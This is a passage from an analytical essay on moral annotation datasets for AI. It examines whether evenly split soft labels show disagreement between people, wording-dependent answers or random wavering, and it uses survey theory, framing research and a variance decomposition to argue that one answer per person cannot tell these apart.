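# Wavering or disagreement? Separating one person's frame-dependent moral answers from differences between people in annotation data

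## How moral labels are collected, and three ways they can split evenly

Moral annotation means collecting people's moral judgments as data, mostly to train or test AI systems. A researcher shows people an item, such as a short story in which someone lies to a friend, and asks a question about it, such as whether the lie was acceptable. The people who answer are annotators, and each stored answer is a label. Some annotators are crowdworkers, who take small paid tasks on online marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Others are volunteers, or members of an internet forum whose votes researchers later count.

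Several annotators usually judge the same item, and on moral questions they often disagree. Researchers can keep only the most common answer, called a majority label, or the share of annotators who gave each answer, called a soft label. If 50 out of 100 people find a story acceptable, its soft label is 0.5, and a model can train on that number instead of a single correct answer.

A soft label of 0.5 means that the answers split evenly, which can happen even when people don't hold opposed views. The label alone therefore can't show that a question is divisive, even if it seems the fairer way to record one that is. Some of the hundred people might have answered differently if the researcher had changed the frame, meaning the question's wording, order or layout, in a way that should leave its moral content the same. Others might have answered differently a week later. To find out, researchers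 have to ask the same people again and know which frame each person saw.

### What five datasets asked

The largest moral dataset here, by number of answers, comes from the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars whose brakes fail. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people. Each visitor sees two outcomes, in which different characters die, and clicks on the one they find preferable. A session has 13 scenarios: two for each of six contrasts, such as young against old or humans against pets, and one with randomly chosen characters. Excluding the random ones, the site can generate about 26 million different scenarios. People could play as many sessions as they liked, but they would see the same scenario twice only by chance.

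Awad and colleagues did vary the frame, and they recorded it. The site switched the left and right outcomes at random and shuffled the order of the scenarios. Their analysis assumes that a person's choice would be the same wherever a scenario fell in the session and whichever side an outcome appeared on. They checked this by estimating the preferences separately for each of the 13 positions in the session and for each side of the screen, and the averages barely changed. That is good evidence that the published global preferences do not depend on screen position, but it only concerns averages. Nobody showed the same visitor the same dilemma again with the sides swapped.

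Shuffling also cannot reveal the effect of something that stays fixed. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran studies with a revised format and concluded that people had appeared to want lives treated unequally because the site used a trolley-type choice, in which one group or the other must die.

For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), Forbes, Hwang and colleagues had crowdworkers write 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", in response to 104,000 everyday situations. Workers also labelled each rule for such things as cultural pressure and legality. The dataset has 365,000 sets of labels, so most rules were judged by only one worker. However, 50 workers labelled each of 400 rules, and this subset is the most useful for studying disagreement. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses these 400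 rules. Its researchers had to ask the dataset's creators for the annotators' age, gender and income, which the public release leaves out. Forbes and colleagues do not describe having any worker judge the same rule twice.

In their writing guidelines, Forbes and colleagues also asked workers not to add inversions of norms they had already written, assuming that such inversions are usually trivial. A worker who had written "It's irresponsible to avoid the chores you are assigned" was not supposed to add "It's responsible to do the chores you are assigned". This is sensible for a catalogue of norms, but it leaves few pairs for testing whether people actually give matching verdicts on both wordings.

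For the "social judgment" label, workers transcribed the verdict already in the rule, whether or not they agreed with it. They could signal their own doubts only through another label, for which they estimated what portion of people would probably agree. An answer of "about 50%" there is one worker's guess about the public and does not count as a moral opinion, even when many workers give it.

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) takes its labels from ordinary online discussion. It contains 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members vote in the comments that the author is wrong, the other person is, everybody is, nobody is, or the story needs more information. The dataset tallies 626,714 such votes, with a median of eight per anecdote. The tallies do not link one voter's answers across stories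 or across days. The record of the frame is also incomplete. Posters can edit their stories in reply to comments, so Lourie and colleagues recovered the original text from a bot's copy to keep later hints out of the data. A late voter may therefore have judged a version that the dataset does not contain.

The same release includes a simpler set, the *Dilemmas*, with 10,000 pairs of actions. Five different Mechanical Turk workers judged which action in each pair was less ethical, and the pairs used to test models got five extra labels. In one pair, all five workers thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Each action appeared in at most two pairs, with a different partner each time. Lourie and colleagues don't mention showing the same pair to a worker twice or making a second version with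 the two actions swapped. They vetted workers with a statistical tool that scores reliability by agreement with other workers. Someone with a steady minority view and someone who clicks at random can both score poorly on this measure.

Some moral datasets focus on shared judgments rather than differences of opinion. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark on justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. It tests whether a model can predict widespread moral judgments, so an item that divides people evenly is of little use in it.

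*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk et al., 2024) focuses on value-laden and controversial conversations between people and chatbots, where its creators expected people to disagree. The 1,500 participants wrote their own opening prompts and rated up to four replies, each from a different model, on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface hid the underlying 1–100 score so that the numbers would not anchor their ratings. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two new replies to rate at each turn.

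Each rating carries a pseudonymous ID, so a researcher can follow one participant through all of their ratings, which the *Scruples* tallies do not allow. The protocol fixes the scale and the sequence of turns but, as *PRISM-X* (2026) describes it, never has a participant rate an identical reply twice or see the same reply under a different wording or frame. The closest it comes to a repeat is in later turns, where the same model gives two replies to the same message. The text of those replies can differ, so a participant may reasonably rate them differently.

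### From noise to information

For a long time, researchers would have seen a 50/50 item in any of these datasets as a defect. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) describe the older practice of gathering several labels, merging them by vote or by averaging, and blaming the remaining disagreement on a confusing task or poor annotators. They think this confuses two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose labels lie far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced or careless. A member of the community that a hateful comment targets may understand it better than the other annotators do, in which case the average is wrong. Merging also disadvantages some groups more than others. Fleisig and colleagues cite Prabhakaran and colleagues, who found that merged labels agree disproportionately with white annotators.

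*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) uses "human label variation" to mean plausible differences between labels, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be valid. Some researchers try to resolve the variation by merging labels or discarding items with low agreement, while others embrace it and train models on the separate labels. Plank sides with the second group and urges dataset builders to release every annotator's labels. Methods that keep and model the differences between annotators are now called perspectivist.

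This corrected a real mistake, and the case against discarding minority answers holds even if one rejects the rest. But Plank lists both a single annotator's uncertainty and genuine disagreement between annotators as sources of variation. Grouping the two does little harm if the aim is to stop people from throwing labels away, but it matters to anyone who wants to read a soft label as showing how opinion is distributed among people.

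Perspectivist researchers are aware of the difficulty. Fleisig and colleagues admit that keeping every opinion conflicts with removing noise, and they report an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which changing the question changed the labels. Annotators were less likely to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code forbade. The clothes were the same, though the two questions differ in more than their frame, since breaking a rule may bring a penalty. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, reviewed more than 110 works on annotator disagreement and found that models rarely represent how instructions are phrased or the order of presentation. They concede that the disagreement in a dataset may mix differences of perspective with confusion and fatigue.

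Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotation teams rely too much on between-annotator agreement, which is how often two different annotators give the same label, and seldom look at self-agreement, which is how often an annotator repeats their own earlier label. They cite Abercrombie and colleagues, who searched more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-technology research and found 56 that reported measuring self-agreement. When Harvey and colleagues raised the idea with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, one replied, "Like, check over your own work? I don't know that that's ever been done."

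Limited money and time probably explain some of this, since a repeated question uses a label that could have gone to a new item or a new person. Researchers also have no agreed rule for how long to wait before asking again.

### One split, three populations

A made-up example shows what we could learn from the missing second question. A hundred people judge whether a lie was acceptable. Fifty of them, picked at random, read wording A: "Dana spared her friend's feelings by telling a lie. Was that acceptable?" The other fifty read wording B: "Dana told a lie to spare her friend's feelings. Was that acceptable?" Both wordings describe the same facts. In total, 50 people answer yes and 50 answer no.

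Standing disagreement between two groups of steady annotators could produce this even split. Fifty people would always say yes and fifty would always say no, under either wording and on any day.

The hundred could also all be wording-led annotators, who say yes under A and no under B. Any two of them would then give the same answer to the same wording, so they do not disagree with one another.

Or everyone may answer as if tossing a coin, perhaps because they have no settled view or are not paying attention. This is random wavering, and it does not depend on the wording.

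| Population | Yes under A (of 50) | Yes under B (of 50) | Yes in total | Same answer if asked again, same wording | Same answer if asked again, other wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steady camps | about 25 | about 25 | 50 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Wording-led | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Coin-tossers | about 25 | about 25 | about 50 | about 50 of 100 | about 50 of 100 |

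A dataset that stores only the total gives all three populations the same soft label, apart from small chance variation among the coin-tossers. Storing the wording with each answer identifies the wording-led population, but it doesn't separate the steady camps from the coin-tossers, because both groups split about evenly under either wording. Telling those two apart requires asking the same people again.

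If everyone had read wording A, the wording-led population would have answered unanimously, and a researcher would have reported a consensus that reverses under wording B. Using a single fixed wording therefore only moves the problem from items where annotators split to items where they agree.

Storing the wording works here only because all hundred people lean the same way. Suppose half of them say yes under A and no under B, while the other half do the reverse. Both wordings then produce an even split, so comparing them shows no difference, even though every person's answer depends on the wording. The left-right check by Awad and colleagues also compares averages, so opposite leanings among visitors could cancel out there too. Detecting them would require showing both frames to the same person.

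Lourie and colleagues describe a related ambiguity. When a model predicts 0.5, it may mean an even chance that everybody picks the answer, or certainty that half of the people will. They changed the model's final layer to separate its own uncertainty from controversy among people. The coin-tossers are a third case, in which each person has even odds of picking the answer. Lourie and colleagues set out to estimate the probability that a random annotator picks a given answer, which is 0.5 for both the coin-tossers and the two steady camps.

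Real populations are presumably mixtures. Suppose that of a hundred annotators, thirty always say yes, thirty always say no, twenty answer according to the wording, and twenty answer at random. The expected result is still 50 yes and 50 no, but only the sixty who always give the same answer have a lasting disagreement. An even split in a moral dataset therefore doesn't show which of these populations, or what mixture of them, the dataset contains.

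## What can vary in a moral answer, and what counts as a view

Besides wording and chance, an answer can change because an annotator clicks the wrong button, rethinks the question, or understands it differently from another annotator. Only some of these differences come from people's moral views.

### Seven kinds of variation

Dana's lie to her friend can serve as the example throughout. The simplest kind of variation is a slip, as when an annotator thinks the lie was unacceptable but clicks "acceptable" by accident. If the researcher shows her the stored answer, she will correct it straight away.

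An annotator who wavers at random might judge a lie acceptable on Monday and unacceptable on Thursday. He means the answer he gives each day, so he has nothing to correct. A frame-dependent annotator accepts the lie whenever she reads wording A and rejects it whenever she reads wording B. Repeating the item with the same wording distinguishes the two, because his answer can change while hers stays the same.

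People also change their minds for reasons. Suppose that between two sessions an annotator learns that a friend has been lying to her out of kindness, and finds that it bothers her. She now thinks that Dana was wrong, and will think so under either wording. Two sessions can't distinguish her change of mind from random answering, because both can produce a yes followed by a no. In a third session, people who changed their minds should say no again, while people answering at random should be equally likely to say yes or no. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, make the same point about political surveys. They cite an analysis of surveys with three and five rounds, which suggests that almost all of the instability in answers was random.

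Feeling convinced at the time isn't good evidence of a lasting change either. Simon (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision but had returned to their starting point a week later. In a second experiment, they returned within 15 minutes.

The remaining kinds are lasting differences between people. Ines thinks kindness never justifies deceiving a friend, and Tom thinks it often does. Each gives the same answer under either wording and in any week. This is standing disagreement in verdict, which is probably what most people mean when they call a question divisive.

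In the data, a stable difference in how people read the question looks the same as a disagreement in verdict. Ines might take "Was that acceptable?" to mean "Did Dana do the right thing?", while Tom takes it to mean "Could you forgive her?" She says no and he says yes, although both think that Dana did wrong and both would forgive her. Asking again doesn't help, because each will repeat their answer. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a language model on people's ratings of its replies. One annotator may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, and checking whether each answers consistently won't reveal the difference. A researcher can replace the ambiguous word with each of its meanings in turn. If Ines and Tom still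 split over whether Dana did the right thing, they disagree in verdict.

Finally, people may differ in how easily wording sways them. One annotator changes her answer with the wording on most items, whether about lies, debts or promises, while another almost never does. This susceptibility may be a stable trait, in which case repeated testing would show a reliable difference between the two, but it is not a moral position. To detect it, a researcher needs many items in paired wordings, some pushing towards yes and some towards no. Someone with a position on lying will lean the same way on related items, while someone who is easily swayed will answer in whichever direction the wording pushes.

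Nobody knows how much people differ in this trait. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, the philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton (2014) notes that if framing changes 20% of judgments, everyone might be susceptible a fifth of the time, or a fifth of people might be susceptible all of the time. The studies she reviewed did not distinguish between these possibilities. She suspects the truth lies somewhere in between.

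### Where unstable answers come from

Researchers have argued about unstable answers, mostly to political questions, since the 1960s. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse proposed that many people have no real opinion on the issues in a survey. As Zaller and Feldman recount his argument, these people politely choose one of the options offered, almost at random. Such answers are now called non-attitudes. Converse thought they were common even on issues that political elites had fought over for years.

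An early reply, *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, rejects this view, using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960 to argue that a person can have an attitude and still give different answers over time. Other critics held that people have stable "true attitudes" but struggle to express them in the vague language of survey questions, so the instability is measurement error. Zaller and Feldman object that nobody has explained what this error consists of, though it typically accounts for half or more of the variance in answers.

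Their own model starts from "considerations", meaning reasons for favouring one side of an issue. It assumes that most people hold opposing considerations on most issues, that they answer by averaging the ones in their mind at the time, and that chance partly determines which ones those are, although anything they have thought about recently is more likely to come up. One of their respondents, a teacher, emphatically favoured higher government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools.

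In the model, random wavering and frame dependence both arise from which considerations come to mind. These vary by chance if nothing in the question favours either side, but wording that mentions a friend's feelings first biases the selection. The model doesn't fit every opinion, and Zaller later acknowledged that the version in his book on mass opinion overlooks attitudes that are harder to shape.

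Psychologists reached a similar position by studying choices between gambles. Economic theory assumes that a preference does not depend on how someone describes the options or asks about them. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews evidence that it often does. In one experiment in a Las Vegas casino, people compared two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and the other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips. People chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet then set a higher selling price on the riskier one. They seem to have relied more on the odds when choosing and more on the prize when setting a price. Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences as they answer.

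Moral datasets also differ in how they collect answers. For the *Dilemmas*, workers chose the less ethical of two actions, whereas PRISM's participants rated replies one at a time. If people construct moral answers as they do prices for gambles, the format could affect which considerations they use.

### A four-way taxonomy

Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to annotation. They sort answers into four types and propose a different treatment for each.

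| Type of answer | What it is | Proposed handling |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference and answers to complete the task | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, and may form another in a different context | Improve the way of asking and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The answer reflects a fault in the measurement, such as a confusing task or an inattentive annotator | Fix the question or screen the annotators |
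| Genuine preference | The answer expresses the annotator's values or tastes, even if these are not yet firm | Train on it, using pluralistic methods |

They suggest several consistency tests for sorting the answers. An annotator who changes her answer when she sees the same item again may have a non-attitude, and one who changes it when the wording changes may have a constructed preference. If she changes it when the options are reordered, that suggests she is taking shortcuts. A genuine preference should pass these tests, fit with her related attitudes and predict what she actually chooses.

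Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that non-attitudes and constructed preferences overlap, and they use the item's content to tell them apart. A routine greeting gives people no plausible basis for a preference, so widely different ratings of it count as non-attitudes. A neutral reply to a controversial question gives people something to weigh, so different ratings of it count as constructed preferences. This rule works badly for moral data because nearly every moral question raises real considerations, so hardly any answer would count as a non-attitude. Yet Converse claimed that people can lack an opinion on the very questions that others fight over. Under this rule, someone who answered a question about euthanasia at random would be credited with a constructed preference.

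In the formal version of the framework, an annotator's underlying preference on an item can be yes, no or absent. The recorded answer also depends on the conditions of asking, including time, wording and order. Ghafouri and colleagues expect anyone who has a preference to give the same answer almost every time under equivalent conditions. Constructed preferences have no value of their own and appear only as a pattern of inconsistent answers, so the formal version also doesn't settle whether an annotator whose answers follow the wording has a preference that the wording distorts, or has none.

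### An argument that wavering is not disagreement

Whether a split between wording-led annotators counts as a moral disagreement depends on what it takes to hold a view. One argument that it does not count runs as follows:

1. People disagree morally only if they hold incompatible verdicts.
2. To hold a verdict is to keep it when only morally irrelevant features change.
3. Wording-led annotators do not keep their verdicts when only the wording changes.
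4. So when wording-led annotators split, they do not disagree morally.

The first premise is reasonable for someone who reads a soft label as a record of public opinion, since that reader wants differences that outlast the session. It may still seem too strict, because it excludes some of what we ordinarily call disagreement. If a wording-led annotator who has read wording A meets one who has read wording B, they will contradict each other about Dana and may argue with real feeling. But each would have taken the other's side if they had swapped questionnaires, so they don't differ in their values.

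Demaree-Cotton gives a reason to accept something like the second premise. Someone who judges an act wrong is committed to judging it wrong when a person with a Scottish accent tells the same story, because an accent can't make an act right. Demaree-Cotton thinks the same holds for wording. But people don't always live up to their commitments. A clever enough question can make almost anyone answer inconsistently, so if a single lapse showed that someone held no verdict, hardly anyone would hold one.

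A weaker premise is more plausible, namely that a person holds a verdict if she keeps it under most of the wordings and orders she would ordinarily meet. Holding a view is then a matter of degree. Ghafouri and colleagues allow for this when they say that choosing A over B in 75% of contexts can amount to a weak preference, which developers can defensibly train on. They make an exception when the choice varies with surface wording, since a model should not learn that variation.

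Ambivalent people are a harder case. Zaller and Feldman discuss Vincent Sartori, whom the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed for a book on equality. Sartori could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought the rich were mostly undeserving, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats" who refused to work. Zaller and Feldman think he has conflicting considerations, and that his answer depends on which of them he is thinking about. They deny both that he has no opinion and that he has a true attitude which Hochschild failed to measure.

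A man like Sartori may care about both need and effort all his life. He lacks only a settled verdict on this question, so the second premise still gives the right result, which is that he doesn't disagree with an equally ambivalent person who happens to give the opposite answer. But his answers do contain moral information. Across several interviews, they would show that he cares about both need and effort, which might distinguish him from someone who cares about only one.

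The third premise assumes that the wording is morally irrelevant, and researchers can be wrong about that. Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that two logically equivalent frames are also equivalent in information only if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the standard example of ground beef, which people rate more favourably as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". The first label may imply that beef is typically less lean than this, and the second that it is typically less fatty, which a sensible shopper would take into account.

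Even the two sentences about Dana are open to this objection. Wording A implies that the lie worked, since she "spared her friend's feelings", while wording B gives only her aim. An annotator who cares about results could accept the lie in the first and reject it in the second without contradicting herself. A stricter test would state in both versions that the friend felt better.

The order of questions can raise the same doubt. Zaller and Feldman describe a Cold War experiment in which 37% of respondents were willing to allow communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked whether Russia should allow American reporters in, the figure rose to 73%. The first question added no facts about the reporters, but it probably made people think about fairness between the two countries, which many would consider relevant. Demaree-Cotton has similar doubts about studies that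 change the person in a dilemma from "Jim" to "you", because people know a great deal about their own motives and abilities and almost nothing about Jim's.

If two wordings convey different information, the third premise is false, since the annotators may have judged each situation consistently. The conclusion still holds, because the people who said yes and the people who said no were judging different situations and so haven't disagreed. But the researcher should attribute the different answers to the question, and has no grounds for calling the annotators unstable.

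### Error, indeterminacy or a context-sensitive view

When an annotator says yes to one wording and no to another that looks equivalent, there are three ways to read her answers, and the argument doesn't show which is right. On the error reading, she has a view, and one of the wordings caused her to give an answer that doesn't match it. On the indeterminacy reading, she has no settled view, and neither answer is more hers than the other. On the context-sensitive reading, her view depends on some difference between the wordings that the researcher thought irrelevant.

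These readings predict different behaviour if the researcher shows her both wordings together and gives her time to reflect.

| Reading | On seeing both wordings | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Error | She recognises one of her answers as a mistake | She settles on the same answer whichever wording she considered first |
| Indeterminacy | She feels torn and can't say which answer was right | She stays undecided, or settles on an answer that depends on where she started |
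| Context-sensitive view | She defends both answers and names the difference | She keeps both and draws the same distinction in new cases |

If people become consistent after reflection, that alone doesn't show whether their earlier inconsistency was an error or the lack of a settled view. Slovic reports that two teams finally eliminated reversals between choices and prices by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The participants may have discovered what they already preferred, or they may have learned to pick an answer and stick to it. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning which of two wordings people reflect on first. If the two groups reach different final answers, at least some people had no settled view to recover.

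Zaller and Feldman's model suggests that there is no sharp line between these two readings. Suppose that 60% of the considerations Tom might think of favour Dana's lie, and that each comes to mind independently. If he answers on the first one, he says yes 60% of the time. If he thinks of three and goes with the majority, he says yes about 65% of the time, and with 25, about 85%. More thought makes his answers steadier because his considerations lean one way. If they were evenly balanced, he would be truly torn, and would still say yes half the time however many he thought of.

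Their interviews suggest that mixed feelings are widespread, at least about politics. Among people asked what had gone through their minds as they answered, between 36% and 48% showed some ambivalence, depending on the issue. Among those asked to talk through the question's main ideas before answering, about 75% did. This counts against the view that reflection uncovers a single hidden verdict. However, the second group had to comment on each side separately, which probably brought out some conflicts that would not have affected their answers.

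### Does framing make moral judgments unreliable?

Philosophers have argued over a similar issue because many of them treat moral intuitions as evidence. Intuitionists hold that some moral beliefs are justified even if the person cannot infer them from anything else. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that framing effects, changes in people's answers caused by the frame, undermine this position. In Demaree-Cotton's version of the argument, moral intuitions are unreliable when they are subject to framing effects. This is common, and we ought to know it, so in those circumstances we are not justified in trusting an intuition without independent support.

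Demaree-Cotton replies that we need to know how likely a frame is to determine someone's belief, not just that a framing effect exists. A frame determines a belief if the person would have formed an inconsistent one had only the frame been different. She estimates this likelihood by comparing groups that saw different frames. If 90% call an act right under frame A and 20% do so under frame B, she infers that 70 in every 100 people would have switched.

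Applying this method to published experiments, Demaree-Cotton finds that on average about 80% of people would have given the same judgment under the other frame. Sinnott-Armstrong's example of a clearly excessive chance of error was 45%. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% reliability is probably good enough for provisional trust, though she admits that her intuitions about the cutoff are not strong. She also suspects that everyday moral beliefs are more reliable than this, because research outside ethics finds that framing effects shrink or vanish when people have strong attitudes.

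Because her subtraction compares averages, opposite switches can cancel out. In the 90-and-20 example, if the ten people who say "wrong" under A would all say "right" under B, then 90 people in a hundred switch rather than 70. The method also misses random wavering, so for the judgments in those experiments, 80% is closer to an upper limit than to a middle estimate. However, she left comparisons with no significant framing effect out of the average, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction.

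Even if 80% is right, and good enough for one person's provisional trust, it may not be good enough for reading a soft label. Suppose that 80 of a hundred annotators always find an act acceptable and the other 20 answer whichever way the wording favours. Half of each group reads the wording that favours yes, and half reads the one that favours no. The result is 90 yes and 10 no, and all ten who said no would have said yes to the other wording. The soft label of 0.9 suggests a dissenting minority of 10%, although none of the hundred would reject the act under both wordings.

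## Why one answer per person cannot separate the two

A real dataset would not record how those ten dissenters would have answered the other wording. Some algebra shows what information is missing and why asking more people would not supply it.

### Splitting the variance of an answer

Suppose annotator i could be asked the same yes-or-no question many times, on different days and with a randomly chosen frame each time, without ever remembering her earlier answers. Let pᵢ be the share of times she says yes. A steady annotator has a pᵢ of 1 or 0. A wording-led annotator who sees each of two wordings half the time has a pᵢ of 0.5, and so does someone who answers by tossing a coin. A soft label estimates p, the average of pᵢ over all annotators.

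If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, one answer from a randomly chosen annotator has a variance of p(1 − p). This is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. Part of it comes from differences between annotators, which is the variance of pᵢ (E means the average over annotators):

Var(pᵢ) = E[pᵢ²] − p²

The other part comes from annotators changing their own answers. Annotator i's answers have a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the average of this is:

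E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] = p − E[pᵢ²]

When we add the two equations, E[pᵢ²] cancels out:

p(1 − p) = Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

So the total variance is a between-person part plus a within-person part. The within-person part splits again in the same way. Let qᵢ(f) be annotator i's chance of saying yes under frame f, so that pᵢ is the average of qᵢ(f) over frames. Her frame dependence, vᵢ, is the variance of qᵢ(f) over frames. Her random wavering, wᵢ, is the average of qᵢ(f)(1 − qᵢ(f)), the variance that remains while the frame stays the same. Then pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = vᵢ + wᵢ, and the whole identity is:

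p(1 − p) = Var(pᵢ) + E[vᵢ] + E[wᵢ]

The table applies this to several populations of a hundred people, all with a soft label of 0.5.

| Population | Between people | Frame dependence | Random wavering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steady camps of 50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 100 wording-led | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 100 coin-tossers | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30 steady yes, 30 steady no, 40 wording-led | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
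| 30 steady yes, 30 steady no, 20 wording-led, 20 coin-tossers | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

In the population with 40 wording-led annotators, each of the 60 steady people has a pᵢ 0.5 away from the average. Squaring this gives 0.25, and 60% of 0.25 is 0.15, which is the between-person part. The other 40 are at the average, so they add nothing to that part, but each person's answers have a variance of 0.25, and 40% of that gives a within-person part of 0.10.

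The column labels are slightly imprecise. Variance between people also includes lasting differences in how people read the question, and random wavering includes slips and changes of mind.

### One answer each

Now suppose that a researcher picks annotators at random from a large pool and asks each of them once. Annotator i says yes with probability pᵢ, but the researcher could have reached anyone, so the chance that her next answer is a yes is the average of pᵢ, which is p. The same holds for every later annotator. If n people answer and k of them say yes, the probability of getting exactly those answers is:

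pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Only p appears in this formula, so any two populations with the same p give every dataset the same probability, however different their members are. A larger n improves the estimate of p but gives no information about Var(pᵢ), which could be anything from 0 (if everyone has the same pᵢ) to p(1 − p) (if everyone is steady).

Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, prove a more general result. If each person answers t times, the data depend only on the averages of pᵢ, pᵢ² and so on up to the t-th power. The between-person part requires the average of pᵢ², so the minimum is two answers per person. They give the example of tossing a large number of coins twice each. If about a quarter of the coins land on each of the four possible sequences, nearly all must be fair, because biased coins would land the same way twice more often.

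Even two answers per person give only the size of the between-person part. Suppose half of the annotators say yes 89% of the time and the other half 11% of the time. Then Var(pᵢ) is about 0.15, the same as for the population with 60 steady and 40 wording-led annotators, although nobody here is steady.

A forced choice between yes and no can also hide that some annotators would have preferred to say neither. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that an even split fits three populations equally well: identical people answering at random, two fixed camps, and people who would all have declined to choose if given the option. They also prove that if two populations produce the same one-off answers, any test to tell them apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of the two. A developer therefore can't use such data to decide whether to average a split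 away as noise or to personalise a model to both camps. In their simulations, a decision rule using only one-off answers did little better than chance. They built the simulations from their own proofs, so this result confirms the mathematics but isn't evidence about real annotators.

With the frame recorded, a researcher can tell that some answers depend on it, but not how much of the remaining variation comes from differences between people and how much from random wavering. If all 40 wording-led annotators say yes to wording A and no to wording B, she will find 70% yes under A and 30% under B. She would see the same percentages if every annotator had a 70% chance of saying yes under A and a 30% chance under B. In that case, none of the variance would come from differences between people. Frame dependence would contribute 0.04 and random wavering the remaining 0.21.

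### Many items

Annotators usually label many items, so we can still learn something about each of them. If one annotator accepts 80 of 100 actions and most others accept about 50, she is almost certainly more lenient than they are, since a fair coin tossed 100 times has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of landing heads 80 or more times.

But two equally lenient annotators can still disagree about particular cases. Ines might reject Dana's lie and accept an unpaid debt, while Tom does the opposite. To find moral disagreement over Dana's lie, a researcher needs to compare Ines's judgment of it with the judgment predicted from her general leniency and from how acceptable other people find the lie.

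Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed in the 1960s to study the reliability of tests, has a name for this quantity. The theory splits the variance of scores according to the conditions of measurement, such as which question someone answered or who marked it. Researchers have also used it for opinions, including those of college students in *Group Differences in Opinion Instability and Measurement Errors* (2023). Verhelst (2004), in *Generalizability Theory*, sets out the basic model, which in slightly different notation is:

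Yᵢⱼ = m + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here Yᵢⱼ is person i's score on item j and m is the overall average. For moral labels, aᵢ would be the annotator's leniency and bⱼ would be how acceptable people generally find the action. The interaction, cᵢⱼ, is how far this annotator's lasting view of this action differs from what aᵢ and bⱼ predict. The error, eᵢⱼ, is the part of the score that would change if she answered again.

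Verhelst points out that the interaction and the error have the same subscripts. Only a repeated answer would give the error an extra subscript. With one answer per person and item, a researcher can estimate the variance of the residual, which is the sum of the interaction and the error, but not how much of that variance is interaction.

Suppose 100 annotators each answer yes or no to 100 items, and the 10,000 answers look like coin tosses. The annotators might hold firm views that happen to follow no pattern, in which case they would give the same answers next week. They might also have answered at random, and then many of their answers would change. We can't tell which happened from one answer per person to each item.

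Real moral views are presumably less scattered than this. Someone who rejects one white lie will probably reject others, and a researcher who finds that pattern has some evidence of a stable view. But she has to assume which items belong together, and she still can't tell from the pattern whether an annotator's unusual answer about one lie was a considered exception or a passing mood.

In educational testing, the interaction is often large. Verhelst reports that in PISA, an international student assessment, the interaction between students and reading items made up 50% to 61% of the variance in each of five countries. Four raters marked every answer, but each student answered each item only once. Verhelst compares such designs to a music competition in which John plays a piece by Brahms once, unusually badly, and the whole jury marks him down. The jurors agree, but they can't say how he would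 play it tomorrow. For the same reason, having several reviewers check an annotator's label is no substitute for asking the annotator again.

Recording more conditions does not help either. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) analyses 14,400 automated essay scores, which cover 300 people, two tasks and several versions of two parts of the scoring software. Each combination has only one score, so the four-way interaction still cannot be separated from pure error.

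Even leniency is hard to interpret, because an annotator who finds most actions acceptable may be morally permissive or merely reluctant to condemn anyone. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* likewise notes that a participant who gives high attractiveness ratings across the board may find most people attractive or may just use the scale differently. It therefore infers personal taste only from the interaction between participant and voice or face. *Warm, lively, rough?*, which concerns impressions of artworks, takes no strong position on whether to count a participant's overall level as taste. The interaction between annotator and action is better evidence of a person's own moral view, but a single answer per person cannot separate it from error.

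### One frame each

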